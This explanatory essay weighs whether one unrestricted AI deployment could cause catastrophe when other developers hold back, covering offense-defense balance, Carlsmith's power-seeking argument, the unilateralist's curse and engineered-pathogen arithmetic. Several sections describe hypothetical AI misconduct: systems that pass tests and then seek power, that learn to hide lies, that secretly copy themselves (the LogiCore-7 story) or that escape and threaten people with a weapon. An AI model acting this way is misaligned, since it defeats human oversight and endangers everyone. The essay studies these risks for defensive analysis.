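# Whether one unrestricted AI deployment is enough for catastrophe when others hold back

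## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) limit their most capable systems by training them to refuse dangerous requests, choosing who may use them and watching for misuse. No world authority imposes such limits on everyone, so their value depends partly on what happens when someone ignores them. Some people who study AI risk think the least careful developer sets the level of safety for all, while others expect the careful majority to cope with an exception.

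Suppose ten developers can each build a system able to break into well-guarded computer networks and help design a new disease. Nine of them restrict their systems and the tenth does not. The *weakest-link view* holds that the least careful deployer sets the level of safety for everyone, so the other nine developers' restraint adds little protection. The *containment view* holds that the nine can detect, contain or outcompete the tenth system before it causes a catastrophe, because they have capable AI of their own and outnumber the tenth developer.

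The tenth developer could be a company that cuts corners to reach the market first, or a state that wants a weapon. It could be a criminal group that downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone with the hardware can run and alter) and removes the safeguards. It could also be a careful laboratory that makes a mistake, though the word "unrestricted" suggests bad intent. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) counts well-meaning insiders who make damaging errors among the threats to computer networks, along with states and criminals. Carelessness seems common in AI too, since existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

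How easily others can stop the tenth developer's system depends on which of these the developer is. A court can enforce an order against a company but hardly against a foreign army. A laboratory that has made a mistake will usually want help stopping its system, while a criminal group will hide.

The teaching programme AI Safety Fundamentals gives several reasons to expect that some developer will deploy an unsafe system even if others hold back. It is hard to judge whether a system is safe, so a developer may get it wrong. A firm that cuts corners to deploy early keeps all of the benefit but bears only a small part of the added risk. And a firm that expects a rival to deploy unsafely may decide that its own system would be less dangerous and rush to deploy it first.

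An *unrestricted deployment* is the use of a capable AI system without the monitoring or the limits on abilities or access that cautious developers apply, whether by choice, carelessness or accident. A *restrained actor* is a developer, user or state that accepts such restrictions although it could do without them. A firm too poor to build a dangerous system is not restrained in this sense. *Catastrophe* means harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human control. A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a week would kill people but fall well short of catastrophe, so an argument that one deployment could cause such an attack is still far from showing that one could cause a catastrophe.

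### Could, probably, certainly

People who say that one deployment "is enough" may mean that it could cause a catastrophe, that it probably would, or that it certainly would. AI Safety Fundamentals makes the weakest claim, that harmful decisions by a few actors, or perhaps by a single one with good intentions, could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Its main example is an organization that deploys a highly capable *misaligned* system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Describing one path to catastrophe that defenders could not reliably block is sufficient to support this claim.

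Showing that one unrestricted deployment is "probably" enough for catastrophe takes much more, because somebody has to estimate how likely the system is to be capable enough, how likely it is to go wrong, and how likely everyone else is to fail to stop it. Joe Carlsmith tried to do this in a six-premise argument about power-seeking AI. The claim that one deployment is "certainly" enough is true only if every defense fails every time, so one defense with a fair chance of working refutes it.

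Many arguments about this question go wrong because one side claims that a single unrestricted deployment could cause catastrophe, and the other responds as if the claim were that it certainly would. People misread the evidence in the same way. When defenders contain a dangerous system, they show that containment is possible for systems of that kind, against that level of skill, but not that the next system will also be contained.

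Repetition also links the claims. Suppose each unrestricted deployment has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Any given deployment will almost certainly not cause one, but across a hundred deployments with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. So someone who holds the weakest-link view can grant that the nine will probably contain the tenth developer's system this year and still expect disaster in the long run. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Later risks shrink if defenders learn from each failure they contain, and grow if each new system is more capable than the last.

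### Minimum, maximum and sum

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways in which individual efforts can combine into a good that everyone shares. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells his main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia where each inhabitant builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. Once the sea tops the lowest dike, the whole island floods. Under this weakest-link rule, everyone's protection equals the minimum of the individual efforts.

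Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains all three rules with city walls. If a single wall is only as good as its lowest point, protection equals the *minimum*. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, protection equals the *maximum*, which economists call the best-shot rule. If the strength of one wall depends on all the labor that goes into it, protection equals the *sum*.

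The difference is large even when the efforts stay the same. For example, the safety efforts of the ten developers might score 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Rule | Protection | Share of the highest possible | If the tenth developer improves from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 out of 10 | 10% | 6 out of 10 |
| Sum | 70 out of 100 | 70% | 75 out of 100 |
| Maximum | 9 out of 10 | 90% | 9 out of 10 |

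The weakest-link view treats overall safety as the minimum across developers, so effort spent on the least careful developer is worth a great deal and further care by the most careful one is worth nothing. The containment view treats safety as closer to a maximum when one good defense, such as a vaccine or a software patch, can protect everybody. It treats safety as closer to a sum when many separate watchers each add to the chance of catching a dangerous system.

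Mixtures are also possible. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. The result is the sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. If the smallest of the ten scores has a weight of 1 and each of the others has 0.1, protection is 1 + 0.1 × 69 = 7.9 out of a possible 19, or about 42%. The tenth developer then seriously reduces the common safety without cancelling what the other nine have contributed.

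Probably no single rule covers all of AI safety. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) match the rules to different kinds of work. Common standards for assessing safety need the summed effort of many parties. Basic monitoring, like disease surveillance, has to exist wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, so its effectiveness depends on the weakest link. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified) would be a best shot that everyone could use.

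The choice of rule also determines whether adding developers raises or lowers the risk. Varian shows that, when some people find it harder than others to take care, a system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable as more people join, because a newcomer may find care unusually easy. But a newcomer may also find it unusually hard, so a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows. An eleventh developer would therefore reassure some supporters of the containment view and worry everyone who holds the weakest-link view.

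Brooks objects to the island example itself, because a worried owner can build a dike around all of his land, including the side that faces his neighbor. Suppose two people split a square island down the middle. Each has a shoreline two side-lengths long, and a full ring around one half takes three. The careful owner can therefore stay dry whatever the neighbor does by building 50% more dike. The pair would still do better together, since a common dike around the island takes four side-lengths and separate ones take five. The careful owner would build three of those five, and the neighbor would build two and use the inner dike for free.

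This is close to the containment view. Universal restraint would take less effort, but protection need not depend on the least careful party. The analogy holds only where an inner dike is possible. A bank can harden its own network against an intruder, but it is much less clear what the inner dike would be against a new airborne disease, or against an AI system that had already taken over the institutions meant to build one.

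### What attack and defense cost

The cost of the inner dike depends on the *offense-defense balance*, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker gains by spending a given amount. The idea comes from the study of war. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example in which a state must invest $3 million to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million, which means the defender pays about 33 cents to cancel each dollar of attack.

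If all ten developers have equal resources, nine of them can together outspend the tenth nine to one and contain its system even where defense costs several times as much as attack. But the nine have products to sell and will not spend everything on defense. If they each spend 10% of their resources on it, and the tenth developer's system puts all of its resources into attack, the nine together spend only 90 cents on defense for each dollar spent on attack.

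No single figure covers every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe stress that a balance belongs to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, and that it can shift as both sides spend more. Their model of software shows how. A system contains N unknown flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw that both have found is of no use to the attacker, who is left on average with

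A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. With ten flaws in all, if each side finds two, the attacker keeps 1.6. If each finds five, the attacker keeps 2.5. At nine each the number drops to 0.9, and at ten it is zero. Better tools for finding flaws, shared equally, help the attacker at first and the defender later on. This happens because the stock of flaws is finite and finding one first allows the defender to close it. The model leaves out new flaws that arrive with new code, and it also ignores owners who never install the patch.

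In biology, defenders can't find the human body's weaknesses first and patch them, and a cure may be much harder to design than the agent it has to counter. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable AI system for predicting the behavior of proteins, which still may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that biosecurity currently favors offense and that AI may increase that advantage. One study is weak support for so large a claim, but the mechanism is plausible.

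Physical force often favors the defender, because troops who advance are more exposed than troops behind cover, though missiles probably favor the attacker. Lohn cites the military rule of thumb that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. He notes that many people believe cyberspace favors the attacker, but that there is no consensus, partly because published estimates of what offensive cyber operations cost differ by six orders of magnitude.

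The same AI system can therefore favor attack in one field and defense in another, as Corsi, Kilian and Mallah observe in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This is a problem for the containment view because an attacker, human or machine, can choose the field where defense is hardest. Even if the restrained developers' efforts add up within each field, overall protection may again be only as strong as protection in the weakest field.

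### Four questions for any case

A harm is reversible if people can undo it, as when they restore files from backups or rebuild a power station. Deaths are irreversible, and so is a permanent loss of people's control over their institutions. Defenders can fail to prevent a reversible harm and learn from the failure, but they have to prevent an irreversible one the first time.

*Who is ahead?* Restrained actors may have *lead time*, the interval between a capability reaching them and reaching unrestrained actors, but the unrestrained developer may instead be ahead. In an early example from AI Safety Fundamentals, about a year after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, researchers at Huawei released one of comparable size, and roughly half a year later about six developers had similarly large models. Size is a loose measure, and some of these models may have performed much worse than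 GPT-3. Lead time helps only those who use it to prepare, and the advantage may run out. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes fields that approach a performance ceiling, where having better models no longer helps the leaders much and the offense-defense balance decides the outcome.

*Correction* means noticing an AI system that seeks power it was not given, and stopping it. In the model of computer intrusion in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), the odds of at least one breach depend heavily on how fast defenders detect an attacker compared with how fast the attacker gets past each layer of defense. Defenders who become slower must add proportionally more layers to compensate. A small change in relative speed matters as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders can slow an attacker by requiring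 human approval for risky actions, limiting the rate of data transfers or locking accounts. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, which gives defenders more time but fewer signs to detect.

A defense sometimes does not have to be in place before an attack. Programmers can write a patch after an attack has begun and still protect anyone who installs it before being hit. Other defenses, like an inner dike, are useless unless they are built before the flood, so someone has to pay for them in years without one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns against assuming that organizations will invest in defense just because it is worth the money, since an attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing.

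## Carlsmith's argument about many deployers and the correction of failures

A dangerous AI system causes a catastrophe only if it gets loose in the world and nobody stops it in time. Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance of each separately in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The estimates are part of a six-premise argument about the years up to 2070. The argument concerns systems that make plans, understand how power works in the real world, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the last column gives the chance that all premises up to that point are true.

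| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against their makers' intentions than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
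| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith calls these figures unstable. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Many readers will now treat the first two premises as settled because AI has advanced so quickly since 2021. Counting those two as certain raises the total to about 10%, even if the other four estimates stay the same.

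Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later corrected to about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate to his own greater optimism about remedies. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) reports a much higher estimate, for a worse outcome and for the next decade alone. A single total like that doesn't show how much of the risk comes from people deploying dangerous systems and how much from others failing to stop them.

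Carlsmith's fourth premise, that some AI systems seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage, can be true while his fifth, that humanity permanently loses power, is false. A trillion dollars is roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas. AI systems could steal money, seize infrastructure and do that much damage before people shut them down. Carlsmith gives the fifth premise a 40% chance if the earlier ones hold, so he thinks people would probably contain power-seeking on this scale. Multiplying his estimates gives an 8% chance of trillion-dollar damage that people contain and a 5% chance of damage that ends in disempowerment.

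### Why somebody deploys a dangerous system

Carlsmith expects that once a few developers can build such systems, more and more will be able to, unless someone actively prevents it. These developers will differ in how careful they are, and some will work where no regulator or court can reach them. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one deploys a system that goes wrong.

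Even careless developers will test their systems, since an AI that visibly misbehaves is of little use. Carlsmith therefore worries more about systems that are useful and behave well in tests, but would later seek power in circumstances the tests did not cover. A system might also break out of its training environment before anyone decided to deploy it, which he calls unintentional deployment.

Carlsmith notes that if AI turns out to be easy to make safe, most developers will be able to do it, and differences in how cautious they are will matter less. He also points out that the pharmaceutical industry has strong competition without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, liability and market pressure. He is also unsure whether the least careful developers would have the most powerful systems. They can spend on capability what others spend on safety, which puts pressure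 on careful rivals, but careful developers may have more money and talent to begin with.

A catastrophe doesn't require any deployer to have bad motives. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want the common good and differ only because they make honest errors of judgment. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

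In their model an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N agents estimates V with a random, independent error and acts if the estimate comes out positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one agent takes a harmful action is

1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is about half with four agents, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. The most optimistic of ten agents overestimates the value by about 1.5 on average, enough to make a clearly harmful action look mildly good.

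Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, if nine of ten developers agree in advance not to act on their own estimates, the chance of a harmful deployment falls from 82% to 16%, because only one estimate then counts. The nine developers' restraint therefore protects people a good deal, since nobody knows beforehand which of the ten will be the optimist. This is a problem for the simplest form of the weakest-link view. But the developers have to agree before they make their estimates. If nine hold back only because their own estimates came out negative, the risk is still 82%, since that figure already includes such cases.

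A developer who understands the curse can also compensate for it by requiring a larger expected benefit before acting alone. If true values and errors both follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is an estimated value of 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore disputes the common idea that the curse affects all agents, however they reason. The objection is correct but offers limited comfort, because the developer most likely to deploy a dangerous system is one who has not made this adjustment.

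Another reply is that people who act alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this possibility. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past the curse may have offset too much deference to authority. The world can also usually recover from a bad leak, so a mostly good record of such acts is weak evidence about an action whose rare bad outcome would be permanent.

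The assumption of independent errors is more questionable. AI developers read the same research, use similar tests and hire from one another, so they may well misjudge a system in the same way. If their errors were identical, the chance of a mistaken deployment would stay at 16% however many developers there were. But if one developer made the mistake, all ten would, and no careful developer would be left to stop their systems.

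### Noticing the failure and stopping it

Correcting a failure can be easy, as when a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith argues that a system's success depends on the opposition it meets as well as on its own abilities, and that this opposition will be much stronger than it was in 2021. Defenders will have their own AI, including specialized systems that make no plans and more general ones that people have managed to align, at least for some purposes.

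A system that hacks better than any human still has to beat the defenses in place at the time, which other AI systems may have strengthened. Outperforming the best individual also doesn't mean outperforming the best organizations with the best tools. To become more capable, a misaligned system may need computing power, money, laboratories and time for experiments. Factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Other misaligned systems might compete with it for the same resources or cooperate with it.

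This is a good argument for the containment view, but it holds only if the defenders can trust their own AI. Carlsmith considers the human position "tenuous" if nearly all of the most capable systems seek power and also drive most of the world's economic and scientific growth. If one of ten developers deploys an unrestricted system and the other nine have trustworthy ones, the problem is therefore much easier than if all ten share a technical flaw. Systems can have such a flaw even when their developers restrict them carefully.

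Weaker systems are likely to misbehave first, while people can still stop them. Carlsmith calls such episodes warning shots, and one may have occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He doubts warning shots will be enough, partly because developers may correct the bad behavior without fixing its cause. For instance, if they penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies people would detect.

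More capable systems can also better predict which attempts would fail, so warnings may become rarer even if the systems are no safer. Some developers will understand the warning and go ahead anyway, because the rewards are large or they think the risk is small. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing when he wrote.

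Other precedents are more encouraging. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States, perhaps too much, and countries have largely avoided human cloning. After a frightening AI failure, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or ban certain systems. Carlsmith thinks such responses could well be enough to prevent catastrophe, at least if AI improves gradually enough for people to learn from each failure.

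### Twenty deployers

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 developers each deploy a system that has a 5% chance of failing by seeking power in a harmful way. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system fails is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. So at least one failure is probable even though each system is unlikely to fail.

Now suppose defenders correct 90% of failures. The chance that at least one failure goes uncorrected depends on whether their successes are independent. Defenders may have a separate 90% chance of stopping each failure, or there may be a 90% chance that their methods work against every system of this kind and a 10% chance that they work against none. The table also shows what happens if 20 developers deploy new systems every year for ten years.

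| How correction works | Chance of an uncorrected failure in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure has its own 90% chance of correction | 9.5% | 63% |
| Correction works for all failures or none, and the odds apply afresh each year | 6.4% | 48% |
| Correction works for all failures or none, and the first year settles it for good | 6.4% | 10% |

None of these figures is the chance of a catastrophe, since an uncorrected failure may still do limited harm.

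Every row has the same average number of uncorrected failures per year, 0.1 (20 × 5% × 10%). With all-or-nothing correction, these failures all occur in the one year in ten when the defenders' methods do not work. Years with uncorrected failures are therefore rarer than under independent correction, but contain more failures on average. This lowers the chance of at least one uncorrected failure in a year from 9.5% to 6.4%, even though defenders are no better on average.

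The risk over ten years depends heavily on whether the defenders' chances of correcting each failure are independent. If they are, even a 90% success rate is poor, and the defenders would have to correct 99.9% of failures to keep the ten-year risk near 1%. If instead there is a 90% chance that their methods work on every failure and a 10% chance that they work on none, the risk never exceeds 10%, however many systems people deploy.

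The outcomes of real attempts at correction are probably partly independent. Different systems may have different weaknesses, which makes the outcomes more independent, but defenders who rely on the same monitoring software share its blind spots. One failure may also lead to others. Carlsmith describes a misaligned system that behaves well for years because an open attempt to gain power would probably fail, and acts only after other systems have thrown society into disorder. Several failures would then happen at once, when defenders were busiest, so a 90% success rate measured in quieter times would be too high an estimate.

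The success rate will also change as defenders learn and new systems improve. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith frames his argument around avoiding a catastrophe, when the aim should be to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this framing may lead people to estimates that are too low. The ten-year column somewhat supports this complaint.

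AI Safety Fundamentals suggests that the danger might end once someone can build powerful AI safely, which may be some time after someone can first build it. Developers would then have less reason to deploy unsafe systems, and safe AI may make society more resilient. The total risk therefore depends on the length of this delay as well as the yearly risk. In the first row of the table, cutting the delay from ten years to five reduces the chance of an uncorrected failure from 63% to 39%.

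### One field or many layers

A single success rate of 90% also hides differences between fields such as biology and computer security. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that if victory in one field is enough for a takeover, an AI that wins in that field succeeds however strong the defenses are in others. They call this the single domain theorem.

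The theorem is true almost by definition, and the disagreement is over whether any field meets its condition. In their hypothetical example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire it again unless people obey. They also think an extremely deadly bioweapon might be enough. By their speculative estimates, biology now favors attack more strongly than any other field.

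They think the law also gives the attacker an advantage. Defensive AI works for people and organizations that have to obey the law. A security company can protect its clients' servers but may have little right to act on other servers. Police can act only in their own territory and only once an AI has broken a law, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. Meanwhile, a hostile AI can spread to any server it can hack and hire people with stolen money.

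But the law also helps defenders. They can raise money, recruit staff and work with the authorities openly, and each crime the attacker commits gives the police grounds to intervene. An AI that gained power legally, through persuasion and ordinary business, would be harder to stop, because it might be too late by the time anyone had the right to intervene. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but Otto and SammyDMartin warn that such powers could themselves be dangerous and that the laws might be hard to pass.

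They answer the attacker's advantages with layered defense, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese that cover each other's holes. In their invented example, an AI called LogiCore-7 passes every alignment test and then secretly copies itself to other computers. Security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitoring system flags the AI's excessive use of computing power. Staff combine the two alarms with the help of other AI systems and isolate LogiCore-7 before it can do much. The story illustrates how one layer can make up for another's failure, but it isn't evidence that real layers would, and a more careful AI might have set off neither alarm.

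Layered defense answers the one-domain argument only if it is deep enough in every field where a single victory would be decisive. If three independent layers each stop 70% of attacks, 2.7% get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If victory in any one of four fields is enough, and each has three such layers, an attacker who tries all four succeeds about 10% of the time. But if one of those fields has only a single layer, the attacker can target it and succeed 30% of the time, however many layers protect the other three. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that the balance is uncertain, and that an existential threat might remain even if developers solved the technical problem of alignment.

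### Failures that add up

Carlsmith points out that many small failures can add up to a catastrophe for which no single system or deployment is to blame. The arithmetic so far leaves this out because it treats each failure as a separate event that defenders either stop or don't. One company's decision to deploy may hardly change the risk, just as one factory's emissions hardly change the climate. Carlsmith's premises allow for this, since the fourth covers the damage that AI systems do collectively and the fifth covers their power-seeking in aggregate. He does not assume that one system comes to dominate the world. AI Safety Fundamentals describes a similar danger, in which many businesses, but only a small share of the total, deploy somewhat capable misaligned systems and humanity permanently loses power.

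Suppose 10,000 companies deploy such systems, 5% of the systems fail, and defenders correct 90% of the failures. About 50 uncorrected failures remain. Each may be minor, such as a system that keeps some money or computing power that nobody meant it to have. If the least careful company had held back, there would still be 49 or 50, so this situation is closer to the sum rule than to the weakest-link view. Defenders would have to take back money, infrastructure and influence from misaligned systems faster than new failures gave such systems more, so catching only the most dangerous system would not be enough.

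## A single release of an engineered pathogen

An engineered pathogen, meaning a disease-causing agent that someone has deliberately altered or built, is the case that best supports the weakest-link view, because a single release can start an epidemic that then spreads on its own. An unrestricted AI system might help someone who wants to start one, or a misaligned system might persuade people to do it. By contrast, thousands of small AI failures may have to add up before people lose control of their institutions.

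The best-known general form of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray balls are ones that do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

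Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main example of luck. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, since other physicists would have found it independently, and they could hardly have eliminated materials as common as glass and metal. Many people would then have been able to destroy a city, and some of them would have done it.

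Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, and states have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

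Whether one actor among many is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on how easy the act is and how much damage a single success does. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive there. If a team like that could instead release a disease that killed billions, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed.

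Suppose AI made ten million people capable of attempting such a release. If one in a million of them tried in a given year, there would be ten attempts, and if each had a 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 40%. Refusals by nine of ten AI developers may hardly lower this figure, since an attacker can take the request to the tenth. Restraint therefore comes close to following the minimum rule, under which protection depends on the least restrictive developer.

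### Why biology may favor attack

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite only one study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that biosecurity favors offense, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which Casey Aveggio and colleagues published at RAND in August 2025. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes five differences that Aveggio and colleagues identify between attackers and defenders, four of which favor attackers.

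A pathogen multiplies on its own, while people have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions and need continual funding. Defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens and altered versions of them, any of which an attacker could choose. Attackers can keep trying after they fail, and one success could be disastrous. Defenders' only advantage is better access to money, laboratories and knowledge, and that advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI improves.

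According to its subtitle, the RAND study identifies and describes "high-level asymmetries". This supports a judgment about who has the advantage, but not an estimate of its size.

Speed is the attacker's most important advantage. If an attacker infects 100 people and infections double every four days, there are 15 doublings in 60 days, and

100 × 2<sup>15</sup> ≈ 3.3 million.

On day 30 the number is only about 18,000, so defenders who notice the outbreak then face one about 180 times smaller than they would on day 60.

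Better AI may help defenders less against an engineered pathogen than in computer security. In January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed a COVID-19 vaccine about two days after they had the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized it 11 months later. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days out of about 340. Most of the remaining time went to trials and manufacturing, and researchers can't speed up a trial much when they have to wait to see who falls ill.

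Governments and vaccine makers have since adopted a target of 100 days. If nothing slowed the spread in the example above, 100 infections would become 3.4 billion in that time. A real epidemic would slow well before then, as people stayed at home and the virus ran out of people to infect, but the vaccine would still come too late for much of the world.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument in an essay that *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes. But he thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense, as *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* notes.

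### When an outbreak dies out

An epidemic shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average the *reproduction number*. If it is 3 and an infection takes a little over six days to pass from one person to the next, infections double about every four days, as above. Measures that prevent a share *c* of transmission lower the reproduction number to

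3 × (1 − *c*),

which is below 1 whenever *c* is more than two thirds. The table starts with 100 infected people and follows the infection through ten rounds of transmission, or about nine weeks. It ignores immunity and changes in behavior.

| Transmission prevented | Reproduction number | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5,800 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 620 |
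| 75% | 0.75 | 6 |

If defenders prevent only 75% of transmission, the outbreak still ends after about 400 infections (100 + 75 + 56 + …). Even measures too weak to end the outbreak give vaccine makers much more time.

A country can limit the spread of a new airborne disease within its borders even if neighboring countries do nothing. If it keeps the reproduction number at 0.75, each infected traveler who arrives leads to an average of about four infections, counting the traveler. Ten thousand such travelers would lead to about 40,000 infections, which would be a serious outbreak but far from a catastrophe.

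The attacker's other advantages also shrink. Clean air protects against any airborne pathogen, so defenders who have it do not need a separate plan for each of 1,500 pathogens. One successful release is no longer decisive. But the measures have to be in place when the release happens or soon after, and the large difference in cost between attack and defense remains.

### Building the defenses first

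Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that people could build such defenses in advance. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he responds to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He guesses that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could reduce transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so they can quarantine, might give a further factor of 3, and treatments that strengthen the immune system a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and his overall range is 10 to 20.

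A tenfold reduction would bring a reproduction number of 3 down to 0.3. Buterin says the combined measures would stop even measles, whose reproduction number in a population without immunity is usually put at 12 to 18. That holds only near the top of his range, since a tenfold reduction would leave measles at 1.2 to 1.8, still high enough for it to spread.

He multiplies the factors as if everybody used every measure everywhere. Suppose 60% of transmission happens in buildings with clean air, and the other 40% in homes and vehicles without it. If clean air cuts transmission in those buildings fourfold, 55% of the original transmission remains (40% + 60% / 4), and a reproduction number of 3 falls only to 1.65. Clean air alone would have to cover nearly 90% of transmission to stop the growth. But if rapid testing cut the remaining transmission to a third, the reproduction number would drop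 to 0.55 and the outbreak would die out. Defenders therefore need several measures at once, but none of them has to reach everybody.

Parts of such a system exist in 2026. Many hospitals and offices filter their air, companies sell germicidal ultraviolet lamps, and some health agencies test wastewater for genetic traces of pathogens. Governments keep stockpiles of vaccines and drugs. No large country has combined these measures widely enough to stop a new airborne disease from spreading. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures would work against AI-related threats.

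The cost of clean air depends mostly on how much space people want to protect. Commercial buildings in the United States have nearly 100 billion square feet of floor space. If better equipment cost $2 per square foot, an illustrative figure, installing it in all of them would cost nearly $200 billion, and homes, electricity and maintenance would add to that. This is vastly more than an attacker would spend. But COVID-19 cost the country trillions of dollars, and cleaner air would also reduce influenza every winter. Actual spending on resilience to AI is far smaller. Bengio and colleagues mention a British government grant program for protecting society that totals up to £4 million.

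Other defenses aim to prevent the release. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check the order and the customer. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe DNA synthesis as a critical control point, but warn that AI-assisted design is straining existing checks. If even one supplier checks poorly, an attacker can order from it.

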